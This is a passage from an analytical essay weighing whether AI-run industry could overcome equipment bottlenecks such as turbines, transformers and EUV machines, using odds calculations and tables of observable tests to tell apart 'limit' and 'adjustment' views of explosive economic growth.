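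Building and running the factories would take few people. Denain and Rivière estimate that producing 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Around 40,000 workers could build the plants, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

The study assumes that ordinary human managers run the expansion, and it mostly leaves out robots that help build other robots. Both assumptions make its later figures cautious, but they do not have much effect on the first delay, because robots that do not exist yet cannot build the first factories. Binder includes robots that build robots, and expects output of tens of millions within a few years.

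Premise 6 is therefore probably right about the first year or two after very capable AI arrives, when makers still depend on their existing plants, tools and suppliers. It is hard to defend over five or ten years, because by then AI could do the work of scarce experts and robots could add labor, and the steps that cannot be sped up account for only weeks or months of today's delays. The main uncertainty is how quickly AI would learn the hardest skills, such as casting blades and polishing mirrors, which nobody has measured yet.

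### AI as a customer

AI also adds to the backlog. Data centres ordered over $5 billion of grid equipment from GE Vernova in the first half of 2026, more than double the total for all of 2025. The company earns about $300 million in revenue for each gigawatt of data centres it supplies, and Strazik thinks newer products could double or triple that.

Using AI to design and run factories would cause very little of this demand. If a gigawatt of chips could do the work of about 3 million employees, as assumed earlier, 100,000 AI engineers would need only 33 megawatts, a small fraction of one large turbine's output. The rest of the demand comes from other uses of AI, and it would probably grow as AI became more capable.

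Better AI could thus raise supply and demand together, in which case waits could stay long even while output grew quickly.

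## Which observations would tell the two views apart

If better AI raises both the supply of equipment and the demand for it, the length of the backlog alone may not settle which view is right. An observation helps only if it is more probable on one view than on the other. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how much it should change anyone's mind.

### How far one result should move the odds

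Let the odds be the probability of the limit view divided by the probability of the adjustment view. After a new result,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result on the limit view ÷ its probability on the adjustment view)

Suppose turbine output grows by only about 10 percent a year until 2030. Someone who holds the limit view might have given this a probability of 0.8. Someone who holds the adjustment view might have given it 0.5, because turbine makers doubt that demand will last. The result would then multiply the odds in favor of the limit view by 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6. A person who began undecided between the two views would end up 62 percent confident in the limit view.

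Suppose a government promises to buy every turbine for ten years, AI runs the factories, and output still grows by only 10 percent a year. Neither doubt about demand nor a shortage of trained people could then explain the slow growth. If this outcome has a probability of 0.7 under one view and 0.1 under the other, observing it shifts the odds by a factor of 7 toward the first.

The table adds an intermediate case, in which purchases are guaranteed and people are still in charge. It also shows how the opposite result, growth clearly faster than 10 percent, would affect the reader's view. Every row is for a reader who starts undecided.

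| Conditions | Probability of slow growth on the limit view | Probability of slow growth on the adjustment view | Confidence in the limit view after slow growth | Confidence in the limit view after faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.8 | 0.5 | 62% | 29% |
| Guaranteed purchases | 0.75 | 0.3 | 71% | 26% |
| Guaranteed purchases and AI-run factories | 0.7 | 0.1 | 88% | 25% |

The probabilities are made up, and a reader with different ones will get different answers. But with any similar numbers, slow growth is only weak evidence for choosing between the two views under present conditions, whereas fast growth would already be substantial evidence. We will therefore learn less if turbine makers keep to their plans until 2030 than if they exceed them.

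A person's final confidence also depends on their initial confidence. Someone who starts out 80 percent confident in the adjustment view would still be 71 percent confident after slow growth under present conditions, but only 36 percent confident if the slow growth occurred in AI-run factories with guaranteed sales.

Slow growth at five makers should count as little more than one weak result, because the five are probably growing slowly for the same reason. Once we know that GE Vernova and Siemens Energy expect demand to fall back one day, we learn almost nothing new from slow growth at Mitsubishi. Shifting the odds by a factor of 1.6 for each maker would give a total shift of more than 10, which is larger than the shift from the single strong test, but this calculation wrongly treats the five results as independent.

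### What to look for

Public data exist for most of the useful observations, though some are rough. Cleveland-Cliffs, Zeiss and Howmet (which casts turbine blades) publish annual reports, but these give revenue more often than tonnes or units. The American government's monthly list of generators leaves out those not connected to the grid, so it will miss some of the power plants that data centres build for themselves.

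| Observation | If the limit view is right | If the adjustment view is right | Where and when to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth when buyers guarantee purchases | Stays near 10% a year | Reaches 30% or more within a few years | ASML's EUV sales for 2027 and 2028, in its results the following January |
| Turbine output without guarantees | Misses the makers' targets or barely meets them | Meets or beats them | GE Vernova's results for 2028 (target 24 GW) and 2030 (30 GW) |
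| Time to make one machine, apart from the queue | Stays the same, or lengthens as factories fill up | Falls, or stays at a few months while the queue shrinks | ASML's clean-room time, until recently 22 weeks; no regular figures for transformers |
| Time to open a new plant | Two years or more in the West, however keen the buyers | Moves towards the 6 to 12 months of Chinese plants | New American transformer plants due in 2027 and 2028 |
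| Output of castings, electrical steel and optics | Grows more slowly than assembly capacity, so new assembly lines stand idle | Falls behind at first, then catches up | Annual reports of Howmet, Cleveland-Cliffs and Zeiss up to 2030 |
| Prices and margins as capacity opens | Stay high for years while output hardly rises | Fall once output has caught up with demand | US producer price index for transformers, monthly; GE Vernova's margin for 2028 |
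| Share of demand met by substitutes | Stays small, or the substitutes develop queues of their own | Rises while turbines are scarce | US government list of new generators, monthly |
| Build times in plants where AI does the engineering | Hardly change | Fall severalfold | Nobody publishes them yet |

The first row is the most useful of those we can check soon. No turbine maker has a buyer like the American government of 1942, but ASML's customers come fairly close, since they have already booked nearly all its capacity through 2027. If ASML sells about 85 EUV machines in 2027, as its plans imply, the result will favour the adjustment view. If it falls far short while customers still want more, doubt about demand won't explain the shortfall, and the most likely cause will be a shortage of mirrors or some other part. That would be the best evidence so far for the limit view, and we would have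 it in January 2028.

Other industries with guaranteed buyers already provide some recent evidence. Denain and Rivière report that American and European output of artillery shells was flat before the war in Ukraine and afterwards grew by about 70 percent a year. Growth in world production of small piloted attack drones rose from 11 to 32 percent a year. Both industries are run by people, and both grew by more than 30 percent a year. But shells and drones are far simpler than turbines, and Denain and Rivière were looking for cases in which a shock had forced production up quickly. The two cases show how far a determined buyer can overcome manufacturers' caution about expanding, but not how quickly production of single-crystal turbine blades could grow.

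Profit margins are harder to interpret, because high margins fit both views until new capacity opens. In December 2025 GE Vernova raised its 2028 target for profit before interest, tax and depreciation from 14 to 20 percent of revenue, according to a company statement on Business Wire. It planned to invest about $10 billion in plant and research between 2025 and 2028, and expected to have at least $22 billion in cash left over after that investment. Its board also authorized up to $10 billion in share buybacks.

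So GE Vernova has the money to expand faster. It may doubt that demand will last or believe that spending more would not get it blades any sooner. We cannot tell which from its accounts. A large customer could find out by guaranteeing ten years of purchases and watching how the company responded. A rise in both investment and output would support the adjustment view, while a rise in investment alone would strongly support the limit view.

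ASML's gross margin also rose, from 54 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 57.5 percent in the third, according to Evertiq. Years of high margins with little extra output would support the limit view, but ASML sold more machines too.

The time it takes to open a plant is a weak test of the two views. Explosive growth is possible with average delays of up to about 4.3 years, at least in an economy that reinvests everything, so a transformer plant opening in 2028 instead of 2027 is little evidence for either view.

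*The AI industrial explosion part 3* assumes that very capable AI, with robot crews, would cut production times by about two-thirds in most industries, but by only a fifth in farming and forestry. A large transformer that now takes up to 80 days in the factory would then take up to about 27. A plant that used AI only for design and scheduling would probably not achieve the full reduction. But if several such plants still needed 75 days after a few years of trying, the assumption would look much too optimistic.

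Even a single new blade foundry would be informative. Nearly all the concerns about turbine supply depend on whether a newcomer can learn to cast blades that a turbine maker will accept. If SpaceX or anyone else did so within three years, it would be stronger evidence than several gigawatts of announced assembly capacity.

### Signs that mislead

A backlog can shrink because buyers have gone away, as it did in 2002 at the start of a slump. Suppose a turbine maker has 116 GW under contract and delivers 20 GW a year. If new orders fall from 50 to 5 GW a year, after three years the backlog is down to 71 GW and the wait has dropped from 5.8 years to about 3.6, with no increase in deliveries. People who hold the adjustment view should therefore check whether deliveries rose before they count shorter waits in the 2020s as support.

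A queue can also lengthen for reasons unrelated to the factories, such as a rise in orders. In December 2025, GE Vernova said it expected its whole order book, including grid equipment and maintenance, to grow from $135 billion to about $200 billion by the end of 2028. ServerNews reports that the order book had reached $197 billion after the third quarter of 2026, more than two years early. Higher prices and the purchase of Prolec GE probably account for some of this growth, but data centres were the main reason. According to Penrod, Siemens Energy took 15 GW of turbine orders in a quarter in which it shipped 6 GW, so it would have had to ship two and a half times as much to stop its queue from growing.

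Announced capacity can mislead in the other direction, by overstating growth. Makers announce factories when demand is strong and can drop them when it weakens. Some finish a plant and never open it, as Hemlock did in Tennessee. If makers never built a quarter of the 35 GW of turbine capacity they have announced for 2030, world capacity would grow by less than 9 percent a year instead of 11. Even a finished assembly hall produces nothing without castings. Counting the machines that customers have received is safer.

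Very fast growth from a tiny base is nearly as unhelpful. Denain and Rivière find that output of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months, and output of four-legged robots every ten months. They regard the humanoid figure as anomalous, partly because so few robots are involved. It doesn't show that output of electrical transformers could grow as fast.

After the arrival of AI that can do any human job, rising machinery prices would not count against either view, because Binder and holders of the limit view would both expect them. Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first because investors would outbid everyone else for machine tools and builders. He thinks more people might even take factory jobs while the boom lasted. Changes in output over the following years would tell the two views apart.

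### Evidence from factories that people run

Nearly all this evidence comes from factories run by people, whereas the dispute is about an economy run by AI. This is the most serious problem with the evidence, and better data on turbines will not solve it.

The historical record should also do little to tell the two views apart, because each side expected it to look roughly as it does. According to a comment on *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?*, South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13.2 percent a year at the peak of its boom, and China's electricity output grew by about 14.2 percent a year from 2004 to 2007. Supporters of the limit view can point out that even these figures are less than half the explosive rate. Their opponents can reply that both countries had to train their workers and could not manufacture new ones.

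Fast growth under human management is better evidence about an AI-run economy than slow growth is. If people can raise EUV output by 30 percent a year, an AI-run industry could presumably do at least as well by copying them. But an AI-run industry might reach that rate even if people can't. Evidence for the limit view is therefore harder to find before full automation.

Some good tests could come early. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss three phases of industrial growth. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, machines build more machines without people, and in the third, manufacturers assemble products atom by atom. The first phase needs no robots, so we could observe it in ordinary factories within a few years.

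People who expect fast growth disagree about how much AI management would raise factory output. Davidson and Hadshar think better organisation alone could triple it. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* implies a gain of only around 15 percent. A plant better than 90 percent of its rivals makes roughly 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs, and the paper treats only about a third of that difference as something AI could remove. If AI-managed factories gained 15 percent, Davidson and Hadshar would have to lower their estimate a lot, but Binder's growth rates would still hold because they come mainly from replacing workers. A 15 percent gain would also be consistent with the limit view, so only a much larger gain would tell the two views apart.

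Another early test, this one for scarce skills, is whether an AI system with robot arms can produce one EUV mirror that Zeiss would accept. Success would count even if the first attempt took years and cost a fortune, since other workshops could then copy the system. Repeated failure, despite good sensors and help from Zeiss's staff, would be real evidence for the limit view.

Growth in world output might also help tell the two views apart before full automation. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports simulations with the GATE model of automation. In the standard version, growth may pass 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent a year when AI can do somewhere between 50 and 70 percent. Potlogea and Ho then add three obstacles: AI developers who capture only part of the value they create, investors who are unsure how much AI can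 automate, and workers who cannot move to new tasks. With these obstacles, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks and becomes explosive only around full automation.

On these figures, world growth of 3 percent with 40 percent of tasks automated would be evidence against explosive growth. But it would be hard to agree on when AI had reached 40 percent. GATE also leaves out the time firms take to adopt new technology and the robots that manual work would need. It has already been wrong in other ways. It implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, and its standard version gives growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves think extremely unlikely. So if growth stays low, GATE may be wrong rather than the adjustment view.

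Other tests have to wait until AI can do everything. One is Binder's forecast that electricity generation would then double in about four years and double again in another two. The first doubling would not settle much, because an economy that merely matched China's 14.2 percent would have 70 percent more electricity after four years, which is not so far behind. The difference shows up in the next two years:

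| Years after full automation | Electricity if Binder is right | Electricity at China's rate of 2004–07 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.2 |

So even the clearest evidence would not arrive until about six years after full automation. Someone who saw disappointing figures in the third year could easily reject Binder's forecast too soon.

Testing whether chips become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling would take even longer, because the economy would by then be 16 times its original size. Part of the question can be tested now by separating chipmaking from the larger industry that contains it in Binder's model. Replying to comments on *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder said this should be easy and that he would add it to his list. If the growth rate in the model then fell sharply, the limit view would gain some support. If it did not, a sceptical reader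 could still object that the model assumes money can expand the industry.

### Forecasts and conditions for changing one's mind

*The Great Inflection?* (2023) is a debate between Clancy and Besiroglu about whether growth would become explosive if AI could do most or all human tasks. They define explosive growth as at least ten times the usual rate for at least a decade, or about 20 percent a year per person. Besiroglu, who also co-wrote the paper that the 30 percent definition comes from, puts the chance at 65 percent. Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, puts it at 10 to 20 percent. By the end, Besiroglu allows that anything from 25 to 75 percent would be reasonable.

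Besiroglu also names three conditions that would convince him a scarce resource could stop rapid growth: the economy must depend on it, even advanced technology must struggle to replace it, and great efforts must fail to raise its supply roughly tenfold. EUV machines arguably meet the first two. No one can test the third without a deadline. Supply that grows 30 percent a year rises tenfold in just under nine years, but at the 11 percent that turbine makers plan, it takes 22. With a ten-year deadline, turbines could count against his view, though he would probably reply that they fail the second condition.

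Clancy's position is harder to test by looking at any single machine. He expects many small obstacles, including materials, data, regulation and the time that experiments take, and thinks that solving old problems may create new ones. He does not think one shortage would be enough to prevent explosive growth, so he would have no reason to change his mind if ASML doubled its output. A better test is to measure what gets finished, such as the gigawatts of data centre capacity switched on each year. If turbines, transformers and chips all became plentiful and that capacity still rose slowly, Clancy would look right.

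His doubts also limit how much the equipment dispute affects the larger one. Suppose someone gives explosive growth a 50 percent chance if the adjustment view is right and a 5 percent chance if the limit view is right. If they think the two views are equally likely, their overall estimate is 27.5 percent. Slow turbine growth under present conditions would lower that estimate to about 22 percent, and slow growth in AI-run factories with guaranteed sales would lower it to about 11. Even complete confidence in the adjustment view would raise it only to 50, because many of Clancy's obstacles have nothing to do with equipment.

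Potlogea and Ho take a similar middle position. They think anyone who gives growth above 30 percent a year a less than 1 percent or more than 99 percent chance this century is probably miscalibrated. In the first article of his series, Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. He would be wrong if full automation happened and owners tried to reinvest, but physical output still grew by only a few percent a year.

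Those who argue from the backlogs have been less specific. Neither Gallino nor Dunlop appears to have published odds on explosive growth or said what level of turbine or transformer output would change their minds. Musk gave dates, but they were for computers in orbit rather than for economic growth.

Both sides could commit themselves by answering public forecasting questions. Denain and Rivière published a set on robot production with the forecasting site Metaculus in April 2026. Similar questions could cover ASML's EUV sales in 2028 and GE Vernova's turbine output in 2030, with separate forecasts for what happens if buyers guarantee their purchases and if they do not.
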